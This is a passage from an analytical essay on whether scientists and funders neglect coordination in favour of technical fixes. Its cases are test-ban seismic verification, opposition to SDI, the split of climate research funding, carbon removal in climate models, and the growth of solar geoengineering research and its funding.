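Early that year, a White House panel under the Cornell physicist Hans Bethe estimated that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, together with mobile inspection teams, could detect explosions down to one or two kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the panel had data from only one contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada. The panel also judged the political merits of a ban, although none of its members was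 a diplomat or political scientist.

In July and August 1958, scientists from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts and thought existing earthquake stations would be enough to monitor underground tests. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts on land, plus ten ships, which was supposed to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified events. The Soviets estimated that there would be 20 of these a year, and the Americans estimated 100.

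The agreement lasted a few months. New American tests in October 1958 suggested that the same network could monitor explosions only down to 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, it was clear that the true number was about zero. Albert Latter and other physicists at the RAND Corporation also worked out that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity might weaken its signal by a factor of 300. A government panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic.

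Experts from both sides met again in late 1959 and could not agree even on how to draw a line through the data. If Y is the yield of an explosion in kilotons and M is its seismic magnitude, the two delegations proposed:

- United States: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

The formulas differ by only about 0.1 at 20 kilotons but by 0.55 at one kiloton. The larger gap mattered a great deal because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were as large as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets eventually put the number at 3,000.

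*Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, by Barth, found that each scientist's position at this meeting matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether to have a ban. Bethe, who wanted a ban, and Latter, who opposed one, presented the cavity theory together. Barth found no instruction telling the Americans to stress technical disagreement, and no sign that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. The data were uncertain enough for both sides to be sincere.

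### Vela Uniform and the two treaties

The dispute turned seismology into a large field. In March 1959, Lloyd Berkner's panel, which had considered the cavity theory, recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, plus $12 million a year for two years of experimental explosions. American seismology had previously received about $0.7 million a year in national support. Richards and Zavales report that the government spent the recommended sums on seismology, and Barth puts the increase at more than thirtyfold.

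The money went through the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. The part of the programme concerned with underground explosions was called Vela Uniform. Bates (1961) described its goal in *Vela Uniform* as a marked improvement in detecting and identifying such explosions. Vela also included a network of about 125 standard seismograph stations, most of them outside the United States. Their earthquake records later supported the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates.

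Vela soon lowered the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Instruments in deep boreholes were five to ten times more sensitive. After congressional hearings in March 1963, the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) that detection had advanced considerably since 1961.

This is large-scale verification research, and it supports the idea that funders decide whether anyone studies coordination. A new funder wanted the work and had results within about three years. But seismologists did the work and published it within their own field, and they gained new instruments, so neither the desire for credit nor the need to retrain held them back.

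American and Soviet diplomats could not agree on how many inspections a full test ban would require. The United States had asked for 20 a year on Soviet territory and came down to between eight and ten, while Khrushchev offered two or three. In July 1963, the two sides gave up on banning underground tests and agreed to ban explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from outside each other's territory. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised an extensive programme of underground testing. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week, and Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty did not seem to have held back the superpowers' weapons development.

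By the late 1960s, monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963, even without the network planned in Geneva. The experts' pessimism, which had helped to block a full ban, was therefore out of date within a few years. That pessimism was probably not decisive, since Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a full ban even if the two governments had agreed on inspections.

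Physicists had also taken on the political question of how much undetected cheating a treaty can tolerate, which they could not settle by estimating how small an explosion a network would miss. Khrushchev had said at the outset that technical talks would only cause delay. James Fisk, the physicist who led the American experts in Geneva, came close to agreeing in his *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*, which sent the new Kennedy administration a technical report with a warning that technical issues should not control positions on the ban.

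Governments agreed on a comprehensive test ban in 1996. Its monitoring system provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, along with sensors for underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. A 1994 design, with about 20 groups of instruments and 30 single stations, was expected to detect events down to magnitude 3 to 3.5 across much of Eurasia and North America. By the formulas that seismologists later fitted to each test site, magnitude 3.5 corresponds to about 300 tons of TNT in Nevada and about 50 tons at the main Soviet site, compared with the 5,000 tons that the 1958 plan had aimed for. The estimates for magnitude 3.5 are rough, because the formulas come mostly from larger explosions and testing in a cavity would weaken the signal. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, even though better instruments had greatly weakened the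 main technical objection of 1963.

### Missile defence and the refusal of Star Wars money

Missile defence was a technical fix that competed directly with agreements to limit arms, since each side could respond to the other's defences by building more missiles. Many prominent scientists opposed it, and the Federation of American Scientists (1969) joined a coalition against deployment.

Scientists who opposed missile defence risked losing government appointments. In 1969, President Nixon refused to appoint Franklin Long as director of the National Science Foundation because Long disagreed with him about missile defence, as Physics Today (1969) reported. Two weeks later Nixon reversed himself and offered Long the job, but Long turned it down. Advisers who kept quiet in public risked having officials misrepresent their advice. *Invoking the Experts*, a history of the debate, describes how John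 Foster, the Pentagon's research director, cited an expert committee's report in support of the planned system. Sidney Drell, a physicist on the committee, replied that it had not made the recommendations Foster implied.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each superpower to two defended sites, later reduced to one. The physicists' influence on the treaty is hard to gauge. The New York Review of Books emphasises the efforts of President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to persuade Soviet leaders that missile defences were destabilising.

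In March 1983, President Reagan revived the idea by calling on scientists to develop a system that could destroy missiles in flight. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon nicknamed "Star Wars". In June 1985, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund began circulating a pledge at Cornell not to seek or accept SDI money. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (1986) reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. Hundreds of British scientists made a similar pledge.

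The pledge was itself a small attempt at coordination, with the usual difficulty that another physicist could take any grant a signatory refused. An SDI office that recruited academics in 1985 received about 3,000 enquiries, and the military's share of physics funding kept growing while physicists were signing the pledge. Some critics of SDI also disliked the tactic. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina wrote that he was deeply concerned about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues.

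Signatures don't show what non-signers thought, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, paid a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, although 77% supported basic laboratory research on it. Asked which of four ways to reduce the threat of nuclear war was most important, 61% chose new arms control agreements. A second poll, of National Academy of Sciences members, came out 461 to 20 against SDI, but it is much weaker evidence because only 36% of members replied and the letter they received opened by calling the programme doomed to failure.

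The Physical Society commissioned its own study of lasers and particle beams, with encouragement from the Pentagon. The 17 people involved included staff of Sandia, a weapons laboratory, and of the Air Force Weapons Laboratory. Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis (1987), in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, reported how far each device was from being useful against missiles:

| Device | Improvement needed |
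|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride chemical laser | at least 100 times the power |
| Excimer laser (ultraviolet pulses) | at least 10,000 times the energy per pulse |
| Atomic iodine laser | at least 100,000 times the power |
| Neutral particle beam | about 100 times the voltage and duty cycle |

The panel estimated that even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to make an informed decision about whether such weapons would work. The study left out costs and arms control, and did not review interceptor missiles in their own right, so it assessed only one family of devices and made no case for a treaty. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos published a 70-page criticism, and Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987) debated ten technical points in print. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* objected that the panel had drawn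 conclusions about all of SDI from one part of it.

SDI also offers some evidence of crowding out. According to *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, the programme stalled arms control negotiations. If so, a technical fix did hinder an agreement, but the president had proposed it and most physicists opposed it. Research on SDI and research on verification could also grow together. Alex DeVolpi, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, said in 1986 that funding there had increased for both.

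### The case against a full ban

Edward Teller, the best-known opponent of the test ban, compared verification to a contest between a bootlegger and the police in which the bootlegger had a great advantage. He told the Senate in 1963 that even the partial treaty would make war more likely, because the United States needed atmospheric tests to learn more about the effects of weapons. John Foster, then director of Livermore, opposed the treaty on technical and military grounds. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported it only if underground testing continued vigorously.

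Their distrust had some basis. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had observed a moratorium on testing since late 1958. The Soviet Union broke it on 1 September 1961 with its largest series of tests up to that time, which it had evidently been preparing for months. The American laboratories were unready because their government had not let them buy even cable, in case it looked like preparation for a test. A second panel under Bethe, who still favoured a ban, concluded that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. The moratorium had no agreed inspections, so the episode counts against unverified restraint more than against the treaty Bethe wanted.

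Defenders of SDI also made a moral argument. A committee of about 90 scientists, roughly half of them physicists, said protecting people from nuclear attack made "good common and good moral sense" and that it was unscientific to reject the idea so early. An SDI official complained that physicists kept criticising the idea of a perfect shield, when the aim was a better way to deter war and pursue arms control.

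### Employer, discipline or politics

Scientists' employers only partly explain these divisions. Teller, Foster and Canavan fit that explanation, but York doesn't, nor do the four weapons-laboratory scientists on Bethe's 1958 panel, which favoured a test ban. In Physics Today in 1983, a physicist with 26 years at Livermore called a comprehensive ban feasible and vital to world security. He also called his views "possibly heretical" for a weapons-laboratory employee, which suggests that most of his colleagues disagreed.

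Employers more clearly affected how physicists could act on their opinions. Laboratory staff rarely controlled their funding sources, so signing the pledge to refuse SDI money might have meant promising to resign. About a dozen scientists, including the Nobel laureates Philip Anderson and Robert Wilson of Bell Labs, instead sponsored *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which called for limits on the programme without committing anyone to refuse its money.

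It can also be hard to tell who an expert worked for. Matias (2026), reviewing Wilson's book *Strange Stability*, describes university and think-tank experts who promoted arms control publicly while privately working for weapons makers. Arms control brought them influence and income, so publicly supporting an agreement was not always a sacrifice.

A scientist's discipline explains less. A 1969 survey found that physicists were the most liberal natural scientists, according to Physics Today's *Survey finds physicists on the left*. But Bethe and Teller were both theoretical physicists, so their field cannot account for their disagreement. Opposition to SDI also extended beyond physics. Members of the American Mathematical Society voted, with 57% in favour, for a resolution against lending the programme scientific legitimacy, as Shulman reported in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*.

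Party politics does not fully explain physicists' positions either. In the 1986 poll, 47% of physicists approved of Reagan's performance and at most 29% favoured his missile defence programme (SDI), so at least 18% of the sample approved of the president but did not support SDI. Beliefs about strategy predict a physicist's position better than employer, discipline or party. *The scientists' opposition to SDI* connects the scientists' technical doubts to a theory of arms control in which peace depends on each society remaining vulnerable to the other. Someone who accepts that theory has a reason to oppose missile defence even if it works, while someone who expects the Soviets to cheat has a reason to want it even if some missiles would get through. But these beliefs are so close to the position itself that they do not explain why Bethe trusted agreements and Teller did not.

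## Who is paid to study how emissions get cut

In debates about climate change, critics often support the charge of neglect by saying that only 0.12% of research money goes to the social science of *mitigation*, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions through technology or policy. The figure comes from *The misallocation of climate research funding* (Overland and Sovacool, 2020). Overland and Sovacool, social scientists who work on energy policy, argued that scientists already understand the causes of global warming and that much of the technology for stopping it exists, so the urgent puzzle is how to get people and governments to act.

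### Where the 0.12% comes from

Overland and Sovacool collected 4.3 million research grants worth $1.3 trillion from Dimensions, a commercial grant database. The grants came from 333 funders in 37 countries (332 funders, according to *Key climate research severely underfunded*, the announcement by Overland's institute, NUPI). To find the climate grants, they searched titles and summaries for keywords. Using nine terms, such as "global warming" and "climate policy", they estimated that climate research received 2.38% of all the money between 1990 and 2018. A list of 89 terms, which added ones such as "wind turbine" and "coral bleaching", raised the estimate to 4.59%.

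The two searches gave an average of about $40 billion for the natural and technical sciences and $4.6 billion for the social sciences and humanities, a ratio of nearly nine to one. Much of the $4.6 billion paid for work on questions other than mitigation, such as how to recover from disasters or how past climate changes affected ancient civilisations. Overland and two assistants therefore read the titles and abstracts of 1,500 randomly chosen social science grants to identify those about mitigation. They included doubtful cases and topics such as climate justice, which worked against their argument. They put the total for mitigation at $393 million, and reported it as 5.21% of climate research funding and 0.12% of all research funding.

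People often confuse these two percentages. The 5.21% is the relevant one for judging whether climate research is lopsided. The 0.12% is a share of everything in the database, including cancer research and particle physics. All climate research received less than 5% of that total, so no branch of it could have had a large share. Social Science Space (2020) explained that the 0.12% figure covered research "on climate change or anything else", but a subheading in NUPI's announcement gives the percentage without the denominator.

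The dollar figure doesn't fit either percentage:

| Total | Size | Share that Overland and Sovacool report | Share that $393 million would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate research grants | $44.6 billion | 5.21% | 0.9% |
| All research grants | $1.3 trillion | 0.12% | 0.03% |

The percentages are consistent with each other. The short keyword list implies a climate total of about $31 billion, and 5.21% of that and 0.12% of $1.3 trillion are both about $1.6 billion. The $393 million may be what the mitigation projects in the sample received, while the percentages refer to all the grants, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Press reports repeated the mismatch. Times Higher Education's *Social sciences miss out on climate change research funding* (2020) described $393 million as 5.2% of the total, one paragraph after giving totals of $40 billion and $4.6 billion.

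### What the money does and doesn't measure

Even with the right denominator, the comparison is uneven, because Overland and Sovacool checked only the social science grants to see whether they concerned mitigation. The $40 billion includes research on ice sheets, oceans and coral, which helps describe the danger but isn't a technical fix. The figures therefore don't show how much went to technical ways of cutting emissions. The social science of mitigation isn't all research on coordination either, since a study of the financial consequences of mitigation counted whether or not it dealt with any rule or agreement.

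Funding probably exaggerates the gap in effort somewhat, because a grant that pays mostly for salaries buys more research time than an equal grant that also pays for laboratories or satellites. But the number of grants was about as lopsided as the money, because the average social science grant for climate research was slightly larger than the average natural science grant. Overland and Sovacool add that social scientists could easily spend large sums on surveys covering many countries if they had the money.

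The dataset also covers only competitive grants, which social scientists rely on less. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022) examined articles that British universities submitted to a national research assessment. In the physical sciences and engineering, 76% declared a funding source, compared with 40% in the social sciences. If climate research follows the same pattern, and a funded paper costs the same in both groups, a nearly ninefold gap in grants would mean less than a fivefold gap in papers.

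But the dataset misses far larger sums on the technical side. Zhang and Jaffe's *Two decades of global energy RD&D data shows greening trend* puts global spending on clean energy research, development and demonstration at about $12 billion a year since 2010. The International Energy Agency estimates in its *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets Data Explorer* that governments spent about $35.5 billion on low-carbon energy in 2022 alone, close to what Overland and Sovacool found for all natural and technical climate research over 29 years. The agency also reports that companies spent $160 billion on energy research of all kinds in 2024. A complete account would therefore show a much wider funding gap, though much of that gap would reflect the price of hardware.

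Whether the funding gap is a mistake depends on what an additional dollar would achieve in each kind of research. Overland and Sovacool point out that the cost of solar panels fell by more than 99% between 1975 and 2012, yet carbon dioxide emissions still grew by almost 11% between 2007 and 2017. They conclude that the shortage is now of social knowledge. Stefan Östlund, a professor of electric power engineering in Stockholm, drew the opposite lesson in Times Higher Education, arguing that because people's behaviour is very hard to change, governments need to invest heavily in power grids, batteries and manufacturing. A third possibility is that politicians already know which policies would work and don't want to adopt them, in which case more research of either kind might do little. Overland and Sovacool concede that their data can't show exactly how funders should divide the money.

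### Counting papers

Social science's share of climate research papers is similar to the roughly 10% of grant money that went to the social sciences and humanities. *A topography of climate change research* (Callaghan, Minx and Forster, 2020) mapped about 400,000 papers with topic modelling, in which software groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. Natural science accounted for 65.9% of the papers, engineering and technology for 26.1% and social science for 10.1%, with some papers in more than one category. The database leaves out most reports and some books, so it probably undercounts social scientists' work.

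Callaghan and colleagues used the map to test a common complaint that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, favours the natural sciences in its reports. They found that the social sciences' share of the citations in its fifth assessment was 1.32 times their share of the papers, while engineering and agricultural science were under-represented. Papers on making buildings more efficient, for example, were over three times as common in the literature as in the citations. Sovacool later cited this study as a challenge to claims like his own. The results are evidence against the idea that the IPCC overlooks social science, but Callaghan and colleagues thought that too little social science on climate was being produced or funded.

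Sovacool's later count was more even. For *Science for whom?*, Sovacool, Daniels and AbdulRafiu (2022) asked the leaders of 1,000 publicly funded climate and energy projects which disciplines they had used. Engineering and technology made up 28%, the social sciences and economics 27%, and the natural and physical sciences 16%. They call the sample illustrative rather than representative because it covered only records in English and a third of the project leaders they approached declined to answer. Some of the others could not remember the grant. The survey also counted disciplines rather than money, so a battery project that included a few interviews may add to the social science share.

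None of these counts isolates research on coordination. Callaghan, Banisch and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Machine learning map of climate policy literature*. They coded 2,580 papers by hand, trained a language model on the results, and used it to search about 1.03 million papers on climate change for studies of policy instruments such as taxes, standards and agreements. They found 84,990, or about 8%, of which 41,138 dealt with policy above the national level. The model makes mistakes, and the search left out papers on energy policy that don't link it to emissions. Even so, it is hard to say that researchers have left the subject unstudied.

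A large literature can still leave important questions unstudied. Of the papers on governance, strategies and targets from 2022, 80% discussed no other type of policy except agreements. Many of them identify technologies that would meet a target without describing the policies that would bring those technologies into use. Only 281 of the 84,990 papers appeared to be systematic reviews or similar summaries of evidence, about a tenth of the rate in research on climate and health. Overland and Sovacool had similarly complained that surprisingly few social scientists asked whether the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, would work or what could replace it.

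### Economists, earth scientists and funders

Economists have long favoured coordination on climate change through a price on carbon. More than 2,500 of them signed a 1997 statement supporting carbon taxes or auctioned emission permits, and more than 3,000 American economists called for a carbon tax in 2019. In 1988, four years before governments agreed on the first UN climate treaty, climate scientists and officials at a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. The accusation that researchers oppose coordination, or never ask for it, is therefore wrong in the case of climate change.

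Research on policy is skewed in the same way. Callaghan and colleagues found that 49% of policy studies concern economic instruments such as carbon prices and subsidies, but these make up only 35% of the policies that governments have adopted. Researchers pay less attention to regulation, which is politically easier to pass, so they arguably neglect the second-best policies that governments use.

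Leading journals in the relevant social sciences have shown much less interest. Sovacool and colleagues cite surveys showing that 71% of the top 300 economics journals devoted under 1% of their articles to climate change between 2000 and 2019. In five leading journals of international relations, the discipline that studies treaties, 0.77% of articles were about climate change between 2015 and 2019. If this is neglect, social scientists are responsible, not engineers. It fits the explanation based on credit, since a young economist who needs to publish in those journals has a reason to pick another subject.

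Funders' rules also contribute to the gap. The environmental magazine Ensia (2020) asked several funders about it. A Canadian council replied that the law limits it to engineering and the natural sciences, but Canada has a separate council for the social sciences, and that council's grants are in the same dataset. The German Research Foundation said it chooses proposals by their excellence and had no special programme for the social science of mitigation.

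In the United States, recent pressure against social science has come from the government. President Trump's budget request of April 2026 gave no money to the National Science Foundation's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, and the foundation then proposed closing it. The directorate normally funds more than 60% of the country's social and psychological research (McMurray 2026, *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science*). It was also among the ten largest funders of social science on climate in Overland and Sovacool's data. In May, the American Geophysical Union and other scientific organisations objected in a letter to Congress, asking it to fund the foundation fully and calling the directorate's work indispensable (Bergstrom 2026, *AGU joins letter in support of NSF funding*). The signatories included natural scientists,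 whose own programmes compete with the directorate for money.

### Carbon removal in the models behind climate targets

The charge of crowding out has more support, and it concerns a small group of researchers who build *integrated assessment models*. These models combine simplified versions of the economy, the energy system and the climate, and many search for the cheapest way to meet a climate target. Most of their scenarios for meeting the Paris targets depend on *negative emissions*, the removal of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. The usual method in the models is to grow plants, burn them for energy and bury the carbon dioxide. According to *Ethics of negative emissions*, about 87% of the IPCC's scenarios for 2°C and all of those for 1.5°C included negative emissions.

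The models use removal partly because they discount future costs. Suppose, for illustration, that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in 50 years will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that is equivalent to $200/1.05⁵⁰, or about $17 today. If a tonne removed later cancels a tonne emitted now, the plan with the lowest total cost excludes any cut today that costs more than $17 a tonne. At a discount rate of 2%, the threshold is about $74. So the less weight modellers give to future costs, the more their models replace cuts now with removal later.

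*The trouble with negative emissions* (Anderson and Peters, 2016) called relying on carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If governments rely on removal and it doesn't work at the scale the models assume, the emissions will already be in the atmosphere. In the University of Manchester's *A reliance on negative emissions technologies is locking in carbon addiction*, Anderson said that many decision makers and even some academics working on climate change did not realise how much the models depended on unproven technology.

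Other researchers replied in *Science* that this criticism would sideline options that might prove important. Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to the trouble with negative emissions* summarises one reply, which compared removal to a life preserver that may not save a drowning person but is still better to throw. Anderson and Peters answered that relying on removal is more like letting someone jump into a torrent because we may later invent a way to rescue them. The two sides are partly talking about different things. Anderson and Peters object to making smaller cuts this decade because removal is expected later, and research on removal can be funded without doing that.

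McLaren and Markusson (2020), in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, argue that since the 1992 climate treaty, technologies have repeatedly first appeared as a way to make a target cheaper and then become unavoidable once other cuts had been delayed. Governments first hoped for nuclear power, energy efficiency and larger forests. After the Kyoto agreement of 1997, modellers added carbon capture at power stations, which made a slower move away from coal look affordable. Bioenergy with carbon capture followed, and later a wider range of removal methods. McLaren and Markusson think a technology's success in the models depended less on its likely effect on the climate than on how easy it was to model and how well it suited current policy. They accept that the modellers acted in good faith.

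McLaren and Markusson's best evidence of crowding out concerns carbon capture. Developers could describe new fossil fuel plants as ready to have capture equipment added later, which helped them to keep building, while the equipment hardly got beyond research facilities. The rest of the history, which draws mostly on British examples, shows that promises and delay occurred together, but the delay may have caused the promises. As emissions kept rising, governments kept asking how to meet their targets, and modellers could find almost no answer without assuming that carbon would be removed later. If modellers had refused to assume this, governments might have cut emissions faster, or they might have dropped the 2°C target. McLaren and Markusson expected that if politicians kept asking for such scenarios as the carbon budget ran out, modellers would have little choice but to add reflecting sunlight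 next.

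## Solar geoengineering and the emissions cuts it might displace

Reflecting sunlight, which McLaren and Markusson expected modellers to turn to next, is the case that most directly contradicts the charge that technical researchers neglect coordination. It looks like a cheap technical fix for warming, but for decades most climate scientists avoided it. They asked governments to cut emissions, which requires nearly every country to change how it produces energy.

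### Copying a volcano

*Solar geoengineering* means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and its best-known form imitates large volcanic eruptions. Balloons or artillery would carry sulphur into the stratosphere, about 20 kilometres up, where it would form tiny particles that scatter some sunlight back into space. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere, and the Earth's surface cooled by an average of 0.5°C over the following year.

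In *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006), the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen used the Pinatubo eruption to estimate how much sulphur would offset the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Six months after the eruption, 6 million tonnes of sulphur were still in the stratosphere. They had a cooling effect of 4.5 watts per square metre, or 0.75 watts for each million tonnes. Doubling carbon dioxide has a warming effect of about 4 watts per square metre, so cancelling it would take about 5.3 million tonnes in the stratosphere at all times. The particles fall out after one or two years, so someone would have to keep replacing them. At Crutzen's price of $25 billion per million tonnes, this would cost between $67 billion and $133 billion a year, compared with the nearly $1,000 billion a year the world was then spending on its armed forces.

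Injecting particles would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would keep acidifying. The particles would also destroy some ozone, though Crutzen expected a smaller loss than the 2.5% that followed the Pinatubo eruption. Their effects on regional rainfall are poorly understood. MacCracken (2006), in *Geoengineering*, pointed out that because carbon dioxide lingers in the air, offsetting a single year's emissions would take roughly 200 years of injections.

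Crutzen saw an advantage in being able to stop the injections at short notice if something went wrong. Stopping would be safe in the first few years. After decades of rising emissions, however, stopping would cause the warming that the particles had hidden to arrive much faster than if nobody had ever used them. Sanborn and Sapinski (2026) call this termination shock in *Who Funds and Who Pays*, a critical study for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation.

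Solar geoengineering is therefore a less typical technical fix than a vaccine or a safer car. According to the political scientist Ina Möller in SRM360's *Different Takes*, the US National Academy of Sciences argued in 1992 that such technologies could be cheaper and easier to coordinate than widespread emissions cuts. This is Weinberg's argument that a technical fix requires few people to decide, and it holds for starting the injections but less clearly for continuing them. MacCracken doubted that a coalition of countries would stay together for a task that brings the typical citizen no immediate benefit. He also thought that a 1978 treaty against hostile weather modification might prohibit a country from acting without every other country's permission.

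### A subject that scientists left alone

Government advisers considered solar geoengineering long before most climate scientists did. Möller notes that a US presidential committee suggested in 1965 that reflective particles spread over the oceans could counteract the greenhouse effect, and that the Environmental Protection Agency considered stratospheric sulphur in 1983 but judged it too uncertain.

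Little had been published on solar geoengineering by 2007, when Ben Kravitz, who now coordinates an international comparison of geoengineering models, entered the field and read every paper on it in "a couple of days". When Crutzen looked for computer simulations of the sulphur scheme, he found only ones from the Livermore weapons laboratory. Edward Teller had also proposed putting reflectors in the stratosphere. So the people working on solar geoengineering were often weapons scientists, who were less involved in the campaign for emissions cuts.

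William Broad of The New York Times reported, in an article excerpted in Resilience's *Environment* (2006), that few journals would publish geoengineering proposals and few government agencies would pay to study them. Clive Hamilton, a critic of geoengineering, wrote in the EuTRACE Journal (2013) that almost all climate scientists had for many years frowned on researching it or even discussing it in public. These are impressions rather than counts, but supporters and critics of the research would probably both accept them.

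In *Paul Crutzen and the politics of the environment*, Fahy (2024) reports that opponents of geoengineering research argued it would take money and political support away from emissions cuts and lend respectability to technologies that might have enormous unforeseen effects. They also objected that nobody knew which governments or institutions would control these technologies. Fahy cites a climate researcher who found it odd that colleagues readily described apocalyptic futures but refused to condone any study of futures with geoengineering.

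The first reason had already influenced policy. In 2001, the Bush administration's climate technology programme held a meeting on geoengineering and prepared a draft report. According to MacCracken, a powerful argument emerged against going further, which was that if a cheap and workable option existed, economic analysis would seem to favour giving up on emissions cuts. Supporters of geoengineering then retreated to proposing research only as a backstop, in case the climate changed unexpectedly fast.

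### Crutzen's essay and the people who opposed it

Crutzen was an unlikely advocate of technical fixes. He shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry for work on ozone, a field whose findings had led governments to restrict ozone-destroying chemicals. In 1982, he had co-written the article that started the study of nuclear winter. He said in his Nobel lecture that humanity could escape nuclear war in the long run only by abolishing nuclear weapons through international agreement.

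Crutzen's 2006 essay began with air pollution. Burning coal releases sulphur, which forms particles that kill more than 500,000 people a year but also offset some of the warming. Mark Lawrence, a former student of Crutzen's, recalls in *Remembering Paul Crutzen* (Lawrence, 2021) that policy makers kept saying they couldn't clean up the sulphur, because the warming it offset would then appear. Crutzen proposed moving the cooling to the stratosphere, where particles last so much longer that a few per cent of the sulphur would produce the same cooling and people would no longer breathe it in.

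Crutzen called the political response to greenhouse gases "grossly disappointing" and wrote that research on climate engineering "should not be tabooed". He wanted modelling first, then small atmospheric tests if the models justified them. He also wrote that nobody should use the possibility of stratospheric sulfur injections to excuse weak climate policy. The best outcome, in his view, would be emissions cuts deep enough to make the injections unnecessary, though he wrote that this currently looked like "a pious wish".

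Even so, a draft of the essay provoked what Lawrence calls "a tremendous backlash" from colleagues, who feared the discussion would distract from cutting carbon dioxide. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote that individuals had opposed publication even after peer review, for reasons that were sincere but "not wholly scientific". The Independent (2006) reported that opponents feared people would conclude it was easier to treat the symptoms of climate change than its causes. Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller, told BioEd Online that people who didn't want to do anything about greenhouse gases would seize on the idea.

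Crutzen revised the essay many times, and the journal *Climatic Change* printed it with six critical commentaries. RealClimate (2006), a blog by climate scientists, called this arrangement unusual and explained that such proposals did "not have a good pedigree". Most objectors worried about what other people would do with the information. This was a political judgement that nobody had yet tested, and atmospheric scientists had no special expertise in politics.

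The response to Crutzen's essay fits the idea that a taboo had been holding the subject back. Govindasamy Bala, one of the Livermore modellers, remembers that the number of papers "went through the roof", while known funding stayed in the low millions of dollars a year until well into the 2010s. The credit explanation also fits, because a 72-year-old Nobel laureate had little left to lose. Stephen Schneider, the journal's editor, said "the messenger was the message". But resistance to the subject may already have been weakening. Möller points to workshops and reports from research and defence organisations in 2003 and 2004, and thinks they probably mattered at least as much as the essay.

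### From $4 million a year to $43 million

The money came later, and SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) gives the most complete totals. SRM360, a website about the subject, compiled them from public records and from organisations in the field, two of which have staff on SRM360's board. Its *SRM Funding Tracker* leaves out payments of unknown size, so the totals are probably too low.

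| Period | Known funding | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | $19.1 million | $3.8 million |
| 2021–2025 | $214 million | $43 million |
| 2007–2025 | $267 million | $14 million |
| Committed from 2026 onwards | $154 million | |

Climate research grants averaged about $1.5 billion a year between 1990 and 2018, based on Overland and Sovacool's total. Annual funding for solar geoengineering equalled about a quarter of 1% of that amount in the early 2010s and nearly 3% in the early 2020s. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the early 2020s figure includes funding for campaigning and a private company as well as research grants. These sums are tiny compared with investment in the alternative, clean energy, which passed $2 trillion in 2025.

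Sanborn and Sapinski found a similar rise, from under $6 million in 2020 to over $60 million in 2025. Their six-year total of $128 million is lower than SRM360's for five years, partly because more than half of the payments they found had no published value. They also seem to have counted differently. Their 2025 figure includes more than $55 million from one British agency, so it cannot also include the $60 million that a start-up raised that year. SRM360 assigns most of the British money to 2026 and later.

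That agency is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds but does not run. SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* puts ARIA's programme at £56.8 million for 22 projects, some of them on related ideas such as thickening sea ice. Five of the projects include planned outdoor tests. Another British council is spending £10.5 million on modelling. The United States, once the leading government funder, has committed less than $400,000 for 2026 onwards, and Britain now accounts for 94% of the money governments have promised.

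Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli start-up, is developing particles for the stratosphere. Its investors have put in $75 million, more than any government or foundation had spent or committed. The company needs customers who want to cool the planet, a commercial interest that Crutzen's critics did not have to consider. SRM360 found no sign that fossil fuel companies were paying for work in the field. Sanborn and Sapinski report that more than half of the foundations and investment firms involved got their money from technology businesses. They suspect that some of these donors hope to avoid rapid cuts in energy use, but the source of a donor's money is weak evidence of motive.

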